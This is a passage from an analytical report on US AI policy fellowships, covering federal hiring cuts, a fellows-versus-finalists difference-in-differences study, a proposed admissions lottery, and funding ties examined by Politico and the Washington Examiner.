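All these figures come from years when the federal government was hiring fairly normally. Early in 2025, President Trump ended the Presidential Management Fellows program by executive order. For decades, the program had brought people with graduate degrees into federal agencies, expecting that some would eventually lead those agencies. By March, agencies had dismissed hundreds of fellows or put them on leave, according to *Young people say they feel crushed after Trump killed the federal fellows* (2025), an Associated Press story published by Fortune. Those affected included an economist who had moved for the job and a housing specialist who was about to buy a first home.

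The program also gave agencies a way to keep fellows. The People Lab, which included the program in its comparison of fellows with finalists, notes that some public fellowships let agencies hire participants directly when they finish. Privately run AI fellowships can introduce fellows to agencies, but the fellows generally still have to go through the usual slow hiring process.

There were also fewer jobs to apply for. The Association of American Universities (AAU) reports that in February 2025, Trump ordered a plan for agencies to hire at most one person for every four who left. Federal employment fell 9.9%, from 2,313,216 in September 2024 to 2,084,618 in January 2026, according to Eos' *State of the Science Federal Workforce* (2026).

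Federal job losses among scientists were above average in at least one field. The number of federal employees in the physical sciences fell by 12% from 2024 to 2025, after falling by 8% from 1998 to 2024, according to APS News' *Federal science workforce declines sharply under Trump* (2026). Government Executive (2026) reports that federal science employment fell in every state between September 2024 and February 2026.

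AAAS placements shrank but did not stop. In AAAS's newsletter *Mar-Apr 2025* (2025), program director Rashada Alexander said the changes were affecting current fellows, the incoming class and alumni. The 2025–26 class had 148 fellows, including 102 in the executive branch and 38 in Congress, according to AAAS's *2025 STPF fellowship template media release* (2025).

The class appears to have shrunk by 47% in a year, from 281 fellows to 148, but AAAS doesn't make clear whether the 281 includes people renewing for a second year. If it does and the 148 are all new, the fairer comparison is with about 215 new fellows (281 divided by 1.3), and the drop is a little over 30%. Either would be a large drop for a program that had been growing for most of its history.

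AAAS's *STPF Program Managers* (2026) lists 15 federal departments and agencies for the 2026–27 year, including NASA and the Treasury. USAID, which the Trump administration dismantled in 2025, is missing, and so is the Environmental Protection Agency. The list doesn't show how many fellows each agency took, so placements could have fallen further or partly recovered.

AAAS has responded by placing some fellows outside government. Six of the 148 fellows were in a new pilot at nonprofits, companies and think tanks, and Vanderbilt University's *STPF Application Is Now Open* (2025) advertised the same option for the following year. This makes the AAAS program a bit more like Horizon's. It should also make the share of fellows who stay in policy look better, whether or not agencies start hiring again.

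Less is known about the Presidential Innovation Fellows since 2025. The program, run by the General Services Administration, was never large. Its 2023 class had 20 people, according to the agency's announcement, *New Presidential Innovation Fellows Will Design Lasting, Impactful Solutions for Government Services* (2023). In March 2025 a page about alumni on the program's website still described it in the present tense but didn't announce a new class. That isn't enough to conclude that the program is still recruiting.

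### When the employer is the federal government

Whether a fellow can move into a federal agency job depends heavily on the year the fellowship ends. Two equally able classes, one finishing in 2023 and the other in 2025, could have very different retention rates, so a drop in a program's figures after 2025 is weak evidence that its selection or training got worse.

Agency fellows can lose both their placements and the jobs that might have followed when an agency's budget is cut. This happened at USAID, which paid for its own fellows. The geoscientists' congressional fellowship has an endowment meant to fund it permanently, and Congress sets its own staff budgets, so an executive order on agency hiring doesn't apply there. But congressional aides can lose their jobs when the member they work for loses an election.

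Because think tanks and nonprofits also hire AI fellows, a program's policy retention could stay high even in a year when agencies hired almost nobody.

The cuts may create openings later, since agencies that lost technical staff still have systems to run and laws to carry out. But the U.S. Tech Force's slow start suggests that fellows shouldn't count on a quick recovery. Someone finishing an agency fellowship in 2027 would be wise to apply to Congress, state governments and think tanks as well.

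### How well the comparison fits AI

The older fellowships resemble the AI placement programs in some ways and differ in others that matter for retention.

| | AAAS | Presidential Innovation Fellows | AI policy fellowships |
|---|---|---|---|
| Background | A doctorate, or an engineering master's and work experience | Mid- to senior-level work in technology | From undergraduates to former senior officials |
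| Length | One year, sometimes two | One to two years | Nine weeks to two years |
| Pay | $88,992 for a physicist in Congress | GS-15, the top grade of the main federal pay scale | $78,000 to $190,000 or more a year for Washington placements |
| Obvious alternative | A university or laboratory | A technology company | A think tank, technology company or AI company |

A fellow's degree affects how easily they can return to their earlier career. 80,000 Hours warns that a year in government can make it harder to return to academia, so some AAAS fellows may have stayed in policy because they could not get the university jobs they wanted. A software engineer can usually return to industry after a year in Washington, which suggests that AAAS's figures overstate how many AI fellows with technical skills will stay in policy.

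Age has the opposite effect. AAAS fellows have ranged from their late twenties to their early seventies and have included professors on sabbatical, who usually intend to return to their universities, and retired scientists, who may not want another job. AI programs have more people at the start of their careers, who are freer to stay. These fellows also have more years in which to leave, so the programs' advantage in retention might be large after one year and much smaller after ten.

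The record of the older fellowships is useful for understanding Horizon, TechCongress and the longer Talos placements because of how long they last. A year is long enough for an office to come to rely on a fellow. The record is much less useful for three-month research fellowships. Most research fellows never work in a government office, so AAAS's figures are not a reliable guide to what they do next.

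Pay is probably the most important difference. A physicist earning $88,992 who becomes a House legislative assistant at the 2025 median of $80,110 takes a pay cut of about 10%. A Horizon fellow on $130,000 who takes the same job loses 38%. A fellow experienced enough to become a legislative director would lose only about 6%, so the cut is largest for AI experts who know little about Congress.

AI companies' higher pay makes the problem worse. The private sector already attracted technologists in the 2010s, and Code for America sent a higher share of its fellows there than the other two programs Schacht studied. Clay's low estimate of how many fellows work at the leading AI companies is some evidence that fellows haven't left for them in large numbers so far. But most of the programs Clay looked at attract people who are worried about AI, some of whom wouldn't take such a job at any salary.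 An engineer who joined a Senate office out of general interest in public service might be easier to recruit.

AAAS's figure of roughly half is a sensible starting guess for the share of AI placement fellows still in policy a year after they finish. The true share is probably somewhat higher, since the field has many new nonprofits and its programs select for commitment. For the share in government two jobs later, Schacht's 17% is a better guide than Horizon's 90%, and somewhere between 20% and 40% seems plausible. TechCongress's 36% falls within that range, but it covers only first jobs in Congress.

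AAAS may eventually be able to measure directly how much AI companies draw fellows away from policy. Six of its 38 congressional fellows in 2025–26 belong to an AI cohort. They serve in the same institution as the program's biologists and physicists and join the same alumni network, so if far fewer of them than of the other fellows stayed in policy, better outside offers would be a likely reason. One departure from a group of six changes the share who stay by 17 percentage points, so AAAS would need to follow at least five such classes and publish how many people it failed to reach.

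## Comparing fellows with finalists who did not take part

AAAS's AI cohort and its physicists are all fellows, so comparing them can't show what a fellowship changes. Brenda Sciepura, Alec Wall and Elizabeth Linos of The People Lab, a research group at Harvard Kennedy School, compared fellows from four American public-sector fellowships with finalists who did not take part. Their study, *Getting Your Foot in the Door*, appeared in the journal Public Administration Review in July 2025.

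In the year after the program, fellows were 30 percentage points more likely than finalists to hold a government job. The fellowship very probably caused some of that gap. How much it caused depends on why the finalists did not take part, and on whether a government job should count as a result of the fellowship when the fellowship is itself a government job.

The four programs were Foster America, Govern For America, the Public Rights Project and the Presidential Management Fellows (PMF) program, which President Trump has since ended. Their fellows work alongside career civil servants for one or two years. For example, one fellow listed on Govern For America's *Meet the Fellows* page tests and maintains the electronic grant system at Michigan's education department.

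The sample contains 2,141 applicants in 17 cohorts. The researchers had education and job histories covering ten years before the fellowship and up to nine years after it, a total of 31,153 yearly observations, or almost 15 per person. The histories came from Revelio Labs, a company that compiles public profiles from sites such as LinkedIn.

### How difference-in-differences works

The researchers used a method called difference-in-differences, which takes the change among fellows and subtracts the change among finalists:

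effect = (fellows after − fellows before) − (finalists after − finalists before)

The numbers in this example are invented. They show the share of each group with a government job.

| Group | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fellows | 10% | 75% | 65 points |
| Finalists | 6% | 41% | 35 points |

The estimated effect is 65 − 35, or 30 points. Counting only the change among fellows would give 65 points, which is far too high because many finalists also found government jobs later in their careers. Comparing the two groups only afterward would give 34 points, but the groups already differed by four points before the fellowships began.

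The calculation assumes parallel trends. Roth, Sant'Anna and colleagues (2022) explain in *What's Trending in Difference-in-Differences?* that the groups may start at different levels, but without the treatment their average outcomes would have to change by the same amount. In the example, this means that the fellows would have gone from 10% to 45% without the fellowship. But if the interviewers were good at spotting people determined to work in government, and those people would have reached 60% anyway, the true effect would be 15 points, half the method's estimate.

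The method also assumes that the fellowship has no effect before it starts. The assumption could fail if someone chosen in February turns down a government job in April because the fellowship begins in September.

The usual test of parallel trends is whether government employment rose at the same rate in both groups before the fellowship. If it did, it is more plausible that it would have kept doing so without the fellowship. The People Lab's ten years of earlier history are long enough for this test. Its cohorts also started in different years, and this staggering makes it possible to partly test some versions of the assumption, according to *Valid Inference when Testing Violations of Parallel Trends for Difference-in-Differences* (2025).

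However, passing the test is only modest reassurance. In simulations with 1,000 units, *Beyond the Illusion of Power* (2026) found that the test detected a small but steady divergence (0.05 standard deviations per period) only 63% of the time. Studies that pass can also mislead, because the random noise that hid the divergence beforehand also distorts the estimate afterward.

The parallel trends test has a more basic problem when applied to people at the start of their careers. PMF finalists had recently earned graduate degrees, and many had probably never worked in government. Two groups of students with almost no government jobs will have parallel trends whatever they plan to do after graduating. In that case, subtracting the earlier figures changes very little, and the study is close to a simple comparison of what the two groups did later.

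*Selection and parallel trends* (Ghanem, Sant'Anna and Wüthrich, 2022) shows why the way people enter a program matters so much. The paper applies difference-in-differences to a job-training program for which an experiment had already provided a benchmark. Without adjustment for people's characteristics, the estimate was far from that benchmark. Adjusting for them reduced the error, largely because the trainees and the comparison group had been so different to begin with. Finalists are a much better comparison group, since they applied for the same fellowship and reached the same stage as the fellows.

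### What happened to the two groups

The 30-point gap shrank over time but was still statistically significant eight years after the fellowship began, or about six years after it ended for a two-year program like PMF.

The later estimates also come from fewer people, because only the older cohorts have reached their eighth year. Unequal follow-up like this can mislead. Voldoire, Ryder and Lahfa (2023), in *Career Modeling with Missing Data and Traces*, concluded that it explained why graduates of France's elite administration school seemed, in an earlier survey, to be leaving the public sector sooner than they used to. The survey had 44 years of data on its oldest class and only 14 on its youngest. The People Lab avoids that mistake by comparing people at the same number of years since the fellowship, but this can't show whether recent fellows will stay as long as earlier ones did.

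After the fellowship period, 57% of finalists who did not take part worked in government at some point. But they were 12 percentage points more likely than fellows to work in education or academia, seven points more likely to work in professional services such as consulting and law, and six points more likely to work elsewhere in the private sector, for example at software companies and banks.

The largest of those differences arises partly because the People Lab counts state universities under education rather than government. A finalist who runs a research center at a public university is therefore not counted as working in government, although the state pays their salary. A donor who wants expertise in public institutions of any kind might consider the gap somewhat smaller.

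The People Lab's *How do public service fellowship programs impact fellows' career trajectories?* also reports no clear evidence that differences in employment or graduate enrollment between fellows and finalists drove the result. The fellowships seem to have changed where people worked rather than whether they worked.

### Why some finalists never became fellows

In some of the four programs, the finalists in the study never got an offer, while in others they never got a placement. These are quite different experiences, and PMF is an example of why the difference matters.

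The Office of Personnel Management (OPM) chose the PMF finalists, but they became fellows only if a federal agency hired them and they started work within 12 months. According to the Presidential Management Fellows Program's *PMF Class of 2024 Finalists Information Session* (2024), OPM picked 825 finalists from 7,193 applicants that year, and only 55% to 60% of finalists had received appointments over the previous decade. At that rate, 330 to 371 of the 825 would not become fellows. In the mid-2000s, the program's *Frequently Asked Questions* put the share of finalists appointed at about 60%.

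So a PMF fellow is a finalist who was offered a position at an agency and took it. Some of the other finalists presumably interviewed badly and would have had trouble getting an ordinary government job too. Others may have accepted a consulting offer while they waited for a background check. Both kinds of finalist lower the comparison group's rate of government employment for reasons unrelated to missing the fellowship, which makes the fellowship's effect look larger than it was.

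The comparison can also make the fellowship look less useful than it is. A finalist who found a permanent federal job through the normal process might have turned down a fellowship they no longer needed, which would raise the comparison group's rate. It is hard to know which kind of finalist was more common, but the large number without appointments suggests that more finalists lacked a suitable offer than had a better one elsewhere.

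Some finalists missed out for reasons closer to bad luck. OPM Office of the Inspector General's *Review of the 2017 Presidential Management Fellows Program Application Process Redesign* (2022) mentions that the State Department dropped out of the program in 2017. State has been one of the main employers of PMF fellows, so finalists who had trained for diplomacy lost many of their best options. Researchers could compare similar finalists from before and after that decision. If the earlier group were much more likely to be in government years later, that would be stronger evidence of the program's effect than the overall gap between fellows and other finalists, provided researchers could rule out changes in the department's ordinary hiring as the cause.

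Selection could explain the whole result only if fellows would have been 30 percentage points more likely than finalists to work in government even without the program. That seems unlikely, because both groups had passed the same earlier stages and most finalists eventually worked in government. But an overestimate of five or ten points would not be surprising.

### When the fellowship is already a government job

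A PMF fellow spent two years as a federal employee with a full salary and benefits, and the agency could then make the job permanent. According to the program's presentation to finalists, on average 99.3% of the fellows who asked to stay received a permanent or longer-term position. OPM (2024) reports that 87% of fellows took such a position after the program. The two figures are compatible if most of the remaining 13% never asked to stay.

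A large gap in the first year after such a program is therefore almost inevitable. The fellows were already in government and only had to keep their jobs, while a finalist working elsewhere had to apply, wait months and perhaps move to another city. People who take government jobs at 27 are more likely to work in government at 29 than similar people who don't.

The effect is still real. If someone works for the government because of a fellowship, the government has gained an employee, however simple the mechanism. But the result is little help in judging whether the training, mentoring or contacts with other fellows had any effect. An agency might have got much the same result just by hiring the same people faster.

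Linos largely agrees about the mechanism, arguing in an interview with Harvard Kennedy School that the competition for these fellowships suggests "the problem isn't motivation; it's access." Linos recommended using the fellowships' single application and clear timetable in ordinary government hiring. Linos also said that the programs help people stay in government. The 30-point figure alone can't establish this, because it combines the fact that more fellows enter government with any difference in how long they stay.

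The researchers could better estimate whether the fellowship keeps people in government by comparing fellows with finalists who entered government by ordinary routes. If both groups left at the same rate after five years, the fellowship's main effect would be to help people enter government. The comparison would still be imperfect, because finalists who were hired without the fellowship's help may be unusually keen on government work.

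### Errors in online profiles

Revelio's dataset is much larger than Clay's LinkedIn count of AI fellows but has most of the same problems. Revelio Labs' *Revelio Public Labor Statistics (RPLS) Methodology* (2025) describes about 104 million usable profiles, covering roughly 65% of American workers. The profiles overrepresent white-collar workers, large employers and cities. People also update their profiles late, particularly after losing a job.

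For its national statistics, Revelio corrects these problems by giving some workers more weight and estimating job changes that haven't appeared in its data yet. These corrections can make a total more accurate, but they don't show whether a particular fellow left the Department of Agriculture last spring. If fellows are slow to report leaving, the fellowship's effect will seem to last longer than it did.

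Purely random errors would have the opposite result. If profiles miss a share *m* of the people in government and wrongly place a share *w* of everyone else there, then:

observed gap = true gap × (1 − *m* − *w*)

With hypothetical error rates of 10% and 5%, an observed gap of 30 points would imply a true gap of about 35. Errors like these make a fellowship look less effective than it is.

Errors that differ between fellows and finalists are more worrying. Voldoire and colleagues found LinkedIn profiles for 54% of officials at the French Treasury but only 25% of prefects, who represent the state in the regions, so coverage can depend a lot on the kind of government career someone has. In the American study, though, fellows and finalists were about equally likely to appear in the data as having any job. This is mildly reassuring, because a large difference in coverage would probably have made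 those rates differ too.

The French researchers filled the gaps with their government's official journal, which publishes many appointments and promotions. American researchers could similarly check a random sample of profiles against federal personnel records and public lists of state employees. Profiles of AI specialists may need less checking, at least outside government. According to *AI-Assisted Programming and Labor Demand* (2026), coverage is particularly good for people in information technology and for professional, scientific and technical workers in North America and Europe.

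### What this implies for AI fellowships

None of the four programs is an AI fellowship. PMF fellows were already employees of their agencies, which could simply keep them, and this probably contributed most to the result. Most AI fellowships lack this feature. A Senate committee, for example, has to find the money to hire a Horizon fellow. Horizon and TechCongress therefore probably have a smaller immediate effect on government employment than PMF.

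AI policy fellowships could, however, have a larger effect than the PMF if very few of their finalists enter policy on their own. PMF finalists had graduate degrees, had already applied for federal work and mostly reached government without the program. A machine learning engineer who just misses a place at Horizon may not know how to get a job on Capitol Hill and may return to industry.

About 36% of the 2025 TechCongress fellows became full-time congressional staff, so the program can't have raised that share by more than 36 points, even if no finalist would have found such a job without it. For the gain to be 30 points, only about 6% could have found one anyway. For AI placement programs in general, an effect of 10 to 20 points on government employment a year or two later seems more plausible, but this is a guess. The effect on policy jobs of all kinds could be larger, because think tanks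 also hire many fellows.

AI policy fellowships would also have trouble finding a comparison group of people who did no fellowship, because a strong finalist whom Horizon turns down may well join TechCongress or IAPS. Comparing that person with a Horizon fellow shows only how much more Horizon helps than another fellowship, and that difference could be very small even if both help much more than no fellowship. Researchers would need to record every program each finalist joined.

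Like AAAS's retention figures, the 30-point gap is of little use for judging three-month research fellowships.

### What one program could learn alone

Suppose Horizon follows its 35 fellows from 2026 and 35 finalists who missed out, and checks two years later how many work in policy. The uncertainty from the small numbers alone is roughly:

margin = 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*₁ + *p*(1 − *p*)/*n*₂)

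Here *p* is the share working in policy, *n*₁ and *n*₂ are the sizes of the two groups, and the factor 1.96 gives a 95% margin of error. If the share is near one half and each group has 35 people, the margin is 1.96 × √(0.25/35 + 0.25/35) = 0.23, or about 23 percentage points either way.

That is too wide to be much help. If 21 of the fellows and 16 of the finalists worked in policy, the gap would be 14 points, and the data would be consistent with anything from a loss of nine points to a gain of 37. If a program truly raised the share by 15 points, a comparison of this size would find a statistically significant difference only about a quarter of the time. The rest of the time, a reader might wrongly conclude that the program didn't work.

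Following 105 finalists instead of 35 helps a little, lowering the margin of error to 19 points, but no number of finalists could bring it below about 17 because there are still only 35 fellows. Combining several classes or programs would work better.

| Fellows | Finalists | Example | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35 | 35 | One class | 23 points |
| 70 | 70 | Two classes | 17 points |
| 175 | 175 | Five classes | 10 points |
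| 350 | 350 | Five classes at each of two programs | 7 points |

Researchers who combine classes should first compare each year's fellows with the same year's finalists and then average the results. Otherwise, a class that finished during the federal cuts of 2025 could lower the estimate for reasons unrelated to the fellowship. They also need to agree beforehand on what counts as a policy job and when to check whether people hold one.

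Larger numbers don't remove the selection effect, however. They just give a more precise estimate of the wrong number.

### A lottery among near-equal finalists

Random selection would solve that problem, and a program could use it without giving up control over whom it admits. For example, a program might have 35 places and 55 finalists. The interviewers agree that 15 finalists are outstanding and admit them. They consider the other 40 about equally good, so the program fills the remaining 20 places by drawing names at random. Years later, researchers compare the 20 who were drawn with the 20 who were not, leaving out the top 15.

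On average, winners and losers would have the same motivation, experience and outside offers. Any lasting difference beyond chance would come from having been offered a place, and nobody would need to assume parallel trends.

Some winners will decline or fail to find a host, and the researchers should still count them as winners. Excluding them would bring back the problem with PMF finalists, because people who drop out aren't a random group. If 60% of winners and 45% of losers later worked in policy, the effect of an offer would be 15 percentage points. If three-quarters of the winners and none of the losers became fellows, the effect of taking part would be 15 ÷ 0.75, or 20 points, assuming that an unused offer had no effect. For Horizon and TechCongress, the draw would have to come before fellows approach hosts, because no Senate office will accept staff chosen by lottery.

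A lottery of this size would still have to run for several years to reduce the margin of error. With 20 people on each side, the margin is 31 points after one year, wider than when comparing a whole class with its finalists. It would fall to about 14 points after five years, or about eight if three programs ran the same lottery for that long. The result would apply only to people near the cutoff, not to the outstanding candidates. But donors would be paying for people near the cutoff if they expanded a program, so the effect on this group is probably the most useful to know.

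Choosing among people whom the interviewers can't tell apart already involves a good deal of luck, such as who interviewed them and whether it was late in the day. A lottery gives each of them the same chance and protects them from the interviewers' unconscious preferences for people with familiar backgrounds. Some people may still think it's wrong to let chance decide something so important to a person's career, but the lottery wouldn't reduce the number of places, and 20 of the 40 would be turned away under any system.

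This answer works only if the finalists are closely matched. A program can check by having two panels rank them separately. If the panels mostly agree on the order, the interviewers know something useful that a lottery would ignore. The program should then limit the draw to a smaller group or not hold one. It should also leave out of the draw anyone it needs for a particular reason, such as the only applicant who can fill a promised biosecurity placement.

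Programs should tell applicants about the lottery before they apply and let them refuse the career follow-up without hurting their chances. Applicants who lose the draw should be free to apply again or join another program, even though this makes the results harder to interpret. Winners might worry that employers will take a fellowship less seriously if it was awarded partly by chance. The program can announce that it uses a lottery without revealing which fellows were chosen that way, and all of those fellows would have ranked above most other applicants to enter the draw.

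## Funding records and press investigations: do outside-paid fellows bring capture?

Even a perfect lottery would show only how a fellowship affects the fellow, while critics of placement programs worry more about how it affects the host office. They allege capture, but some think the fellows serve AI companies and others think they serve a movement that wants to restrain those companies. Grant databases and tax filings show fairly well who paid for the early fellows. It is much harder to establish whether the money changed any policy, and neither of the two main press investigations did so.

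### Who pays for Horizon

The first funding came from Open Philanthropy, which recommended $2,869,940 in January 2022 for what became Horizon's first class. That is about $191,000 for each of the 15 fellows, including the cost of running the program. Five of them worked in government, including one in Senator Martin Heinrich's office and one for a Senate Commerce subcommittee. The other ten went to think tanks and similar nonprofits, some of which received grants of their own.

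Once Horizon was a separate organization, it received a much larger grant of $11,837,990 for general support from Good Ventures, the foundation of Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna. Grantable, a database built from tax filings, dates the grant to 2023, but Horizon probably counted it as income in 2022. Civic Intelligence, a site that republishes nonprofits' filings, puts Horizon's 2022 revenue at $11,937,990, exactly the Good Ventures grant plus $100,000 from the Open Philanthropy Action Fund. If the match isn't a coincidence, all of Horizon's income in its first year came from one couple's philanthropic network.

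The later donors are harder to identify. Horizon's revenue in 2024 was $13.1 million, and Grantable attributes $10.9 million in that year to the National Philanthropic Trust and Vanguard Charitable. Both manage donor-advised funds, which let people pay into an account and recommend grants from it. The filings list the fund but not the person. The Silicon Valley Community Foundation, which also passes on money for wealthy individuals, gave another $6.5 million. Public records don't show whether Horizon has found many new backers or the original ones are giving by another route.

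Horizon's savings give it some independence from its donors. It spent $5.2 million in 2024 and ended the year with $20 million in assets, enough for almost four years at that rate. Horizon also says it accepts no corporate or government money, according to fundsforNGOs, a site that profiles nonprofits.

### Research programs and their hosts

Open Philanthropy also paid for fellowships at RAND, mostly through gifts that RAND's president, Jason Matheny, could spend as he chose. In April 2023, it gave $5.5 million, which Matheny put toward a technology policy training program and a research fund. Open Philanthropy's *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives* records a further $10.5 million that October. The training program and research fund received another $2.5 million in April 2024, according to *RAND Corporation Emerging Technology Fellowships and Research 2024*.

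In July 2024 Open Philanthropy gave RAND $5 million more. A later gift of $6 million, described in Open Philanthropy's *RAND Corporation Technology and Security Policy Center*, went to the center where RAND's policy fellows worked. Good Ventures' *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives (2025)* lists another gift of $2.5 million in May 2025, again partly for the training program. The six gifts total $32 million, but the grant pages don't show how much of that paid for fellows.

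The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), where Horizon's co-founder Remco Zwetsloot used to work, received even more. Grantable's *Good Ventures Foundation* lists $17.9 million for 2023 alone. CSET and RAND have both hosted Horizon fellows, so the same donors have sometimes paid for a fellow, the fellow's supervisor and their office.

| Recipient | Source of money | Amount | Purpose |
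|---|---|---|---|
| Horizon's first class, 2022 | Open Philanthropy | $2.9 million | Fellows, some hosts and running costs |
| Horizon, dated 2023 | Good Ventures | $11.8 million | General support |
| Horizon, 2024 | Two managers of donor-advised funds | $10.9 million | Donors not named |
| RAND, since 2023 | Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures | $32 million in six gifts | Training, research and new centers |
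| ERA, 2025 | Open Philanthropy | $2.3 million | Two research fellowships and a conference |
| AAAS's AI fellows, 2023 | Five technology companies | About 35% of the budget | Fellows in Senate offices |

The ERA figure comes from Longterm Wiki's *ERA*, which copies the funder's records. The table has no amounts for GovAI or IAPS.

### Money from technology companies

AI companies have helped pay for congressional fellows more directly. Bordelon (2023), in *Key Congress Staffers in AI Debate Are Funded by Tech Giants*, reported that Microsoft, OpenAI, Google, IBM and Nvidia supplied about 35% of the money for a new group of six AI fellows at AAAS. Craig Mundie, a former Microsoft executive who still advised its chief executive and also advised OpenAI, proposed the group to the head of AAAS over dinner in July 2023, then wrote to friends who ran AI companies. By October the fellows were working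 for five senators and the Senate Banking Committee.

AAAS said the companies had no say in who became a fellow or where fellows worked. Mundie defended the companies' involvement by arguing that good policy needs people "who actually are doing the stuff." That is a decent reason to consult companies, but it does little to justify having them pay the staff who consult them. The arrangement was unusual for AAAS, which gets most of its fellowship money from the federal government, science foundations and nonprofits.

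Horizon gave the same group $150,000 from what Zwetsloot called "leftover general funds." Heinrich and Senator Mike Rounds already had fellows paid with Open Philanthropy money, so each senator now had a fellow from each network.

Some corporate sponsorship was more visible. The Congressional Black Caucus Foundation had two technology fellows in House offices, one "presented by" Google and the other by Facebook, and anyone who looked them up could see which company was paying. Zach Graves of the Foundation for American Innovation called the logos probably legal and "almost certainly" unethical. Google and Meta said they had no influence over the choice of fellows or offices.

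Google also runs its own fellowship, which places fellows outside government. Google's *Summer 2026 U.S. Host Organizations* lists 21 hosts. NetChoice, TechNet and the Computer & Communications Industry Association are trade groups that represent technology companies. Others, such as Public Knowledge and the Asian American Justice Center, work on consumer protection or civil rights. The list also includes the R Street Institute and the Foundation for American Innovation, which both teach AI policy to congressional staff. A Google fellow at NetChoice monitors and writes about technology proposals, and that writing may well reach Senate aides even though the fellow doesn't work in a Senate office.

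TechCongress has chosen different funders. LinkedIn's co-founder, Reid Hoffman, was its first financial backer, but by 2023 it had stopped taking corporate money and relied on philanthropies such as the Knight and Ford Foundations. But it isn't fully separate from the other programs. Impala, a site for fundraisers, reports that Horizon granted $240,000 to TechCongress and $544,000 to the Federation of American Scientists.

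### What Politico found in 2023

Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*, from October 2023, made AI fellowships controversial. It established that Horizon fellows worked for Heinrich, Rounds and Todd Young, Senate Majority Leader Chuck Schumer's three main allies on AI legislation. Another fellow, who had come straight from OpenAI, worked for Senator Richard Blumenthal, who was planning a licensing system for advanced AI. Photographs showed at least two Horizon fellows at a closed Senate meeting with technology executives.

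Horizon and Open Philanthropy said they didn't screen applicants for their beliefs about long-term AI risk. But an August 2022 document found by Politico said the fellowship would consider people who shared Open Philanthropy's "interests in global catastrophic risks." It also said the program valued ideological diversity and didn't expect fellows to hold a particular worldview. An applicant who read the document would have known which interests to mention, though it fell well short of a loyalty test. The wording was no longer on Horizon's site when Politico looked.

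Open Philanthropy had extensive financial and personal ties to AI companies. It had given OpenAI $30 million in 2017, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had led an investment in Moskovitz's software company in 2016. Moskovitz had also invested in Anthropic. Luke Muehlhauser, who recommended several of the RAND gifts, sat on Anthropic's board, and Open Philanthropy's former chief executive was married to Anthropic's president.

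Politico inferred from this that the network might divert Congress from AI's present harms and lead it to rules that would protect the largest companies. The evidence for this is thin. Blumenthal's office wouldn't say whether its fellow was working on licensing. Heinrich's office said its fellow always worked under senior staff. Young's fellow specialized in biosecurity and had "limited involvement" in AI policy, according to a spokesperson. The Senate Commerce Committee said its fellow had mostly worked on the CHIPS and Science Act, and it had since hired the fellow full time.

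The clearest example of policy advocacy in the article didn't involve a fellow. Jeff Alstott, a RAND scientist, wrote a detailed proposal for licensing AI and said he had shared it with about 40 congressional staffers. He asked them to keep it off the public internet because, RAND said, it wasn't final. If Alstott could reach that many staffers by himself, the network didn't need fellows to get a proposal into Senate offices, though a fellow there might have made those offices more receptive.

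### The Examiner and Senator Banks

In November 2025, the Washington Examiner, a conservative outlet, examined Horizon in *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*. The article focused on export controls, which limit the sale of advanced chips to China. Many effective altruists support these controls, as do many national security hawks.

The Examiner found two fellows whose Horizon profiles mention export controls. One had supported export controls on the staff of the House Foreign Affairs Committee. The other, a data scientist at the Commerce Department bureau that administers them, had researched whether the controls could reduce risks from combining AI and biology. Both received offers to stay in government. These profiles are good evidence that fellows work on policies their funders care about, but someone at that bureau would probably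 work on export controls regardless of who paid their salary.

In August 2025, Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, introduced the GAIN AI Act, which would give American customers priority over foreign ones for the best chips. The Senate then added it to its version of the annual defense bill. Banks had hosted a Horizon fellow, and during that time his office and Senator Elizabeth Warren's wrote letters together about Nvidia's relationship with China. The Examiner asked whether the fellow had helped shape the bill, but Banks's office didn't respond.

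That silence is weak evidence, since congressional offices ignore many reporters' questions. The sequence of events is weak evidence too. An office that already planned to work on chips would have had good reason to choose a fellow who understood them, so the senator's interest could explain both the fellow and the bill. The same selection effect complicates claims about fellows' careers, although here the office does the selecting.

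The Examiner's article does not report whether Banks had taken up chip exports before the fellow arrived, who wrote the first draft of the bill, or whether other staff knew enough about chips to write it themselves. If Banks was already working on chip exports, the fellow probably affected the details of the bill rather than its existence. The fellow might have helped, because helping with such bills is part of the job, but it is unknown whether Banks would have introduced a different bill, or none, without the fellow.

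### Serving the companies or restraining them?

Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, told Politico that the AI industry was "inserting its staffers into Congress" and called this a conflict of interest. The Examiner repeated the quotation two years later. But its main example was a bill that would restrict how Nvidia sells its chips, which staffers serving the AI industry would be unlikely to write.

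Capture is possible even when a bill hurts one AI company, because AI companies have different interests. A bill that puts American chip buyers first could help a company that needs chips and hurt the one that makes them. Still, the accusation that fellows serve companies needs different evidence from the accusation that they serve effective altruism.

| | Serving AI companies | Serving a movement worried about AI |
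|---|---|---|
| Main example | AAAS's 2023 AI fellows | Horizon |
| Evidence from funding | Five companies paid about 35% | One couple's network supplied nearly all the early money |
| What influence might produce | Weaker rules, or rules that exclude smaller rivals | Licensing, export controls and a focus on catastrophic risk |
| Main reason for doubt | Companies didn't choose the fellows or offices | Hosts direct the work, and no investigation identified a policy a fellow changed |

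*The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington* (Lazzaro, 2023), a Fortune newsletter, describes Open Philanthropy's fellows as an attempt by "Silicon Valley forces" to influence officials from the inside, then immediately discusses the nearly $69 million that five technology companies spent on lobbying in 2022. Readers could easily conclude from this that the fellows and the lobbyists wanted the same things.

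Outside-paid fellows might have brought capture on licensing. Altman had urged Congress to license companies that build advanced AI. Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, told Politico that a licensing system would entrench the largest companies because only some could cope with it. Mike Levine, an Open Philanthropy spokesperson, argued that rules for the most advanced models would instead burden companies like OpenAI and Anthropic and give start-ups an advantage. Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark had opposed licensing because it "looks like picking winners."

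Whether Raji or Levine is right depends mostly on the details of the rule. Suppose a license costs $5 million. That is 0.5% of the budget for a company that spends $1 billion on a model, but half the budget for one that spends $10 million. If every developer needs a license, Raji is right. If the rule covers only models that cost more than $100 million, the smaller company pays nothing and Levine has the better argument, at least until that company grows. It is impossible to tell whom a fellow's work on licensing would help without knowing where the fellow wanted to set the threshold.

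Moskovitz promised to put any returns from Anthropic back into philanthropy, which is a fairly good answer to the suspicion that he would profit personally. But a financial connection remains, because the philanthropy has more to spend if Anthropic does well.

### The critics' best argument

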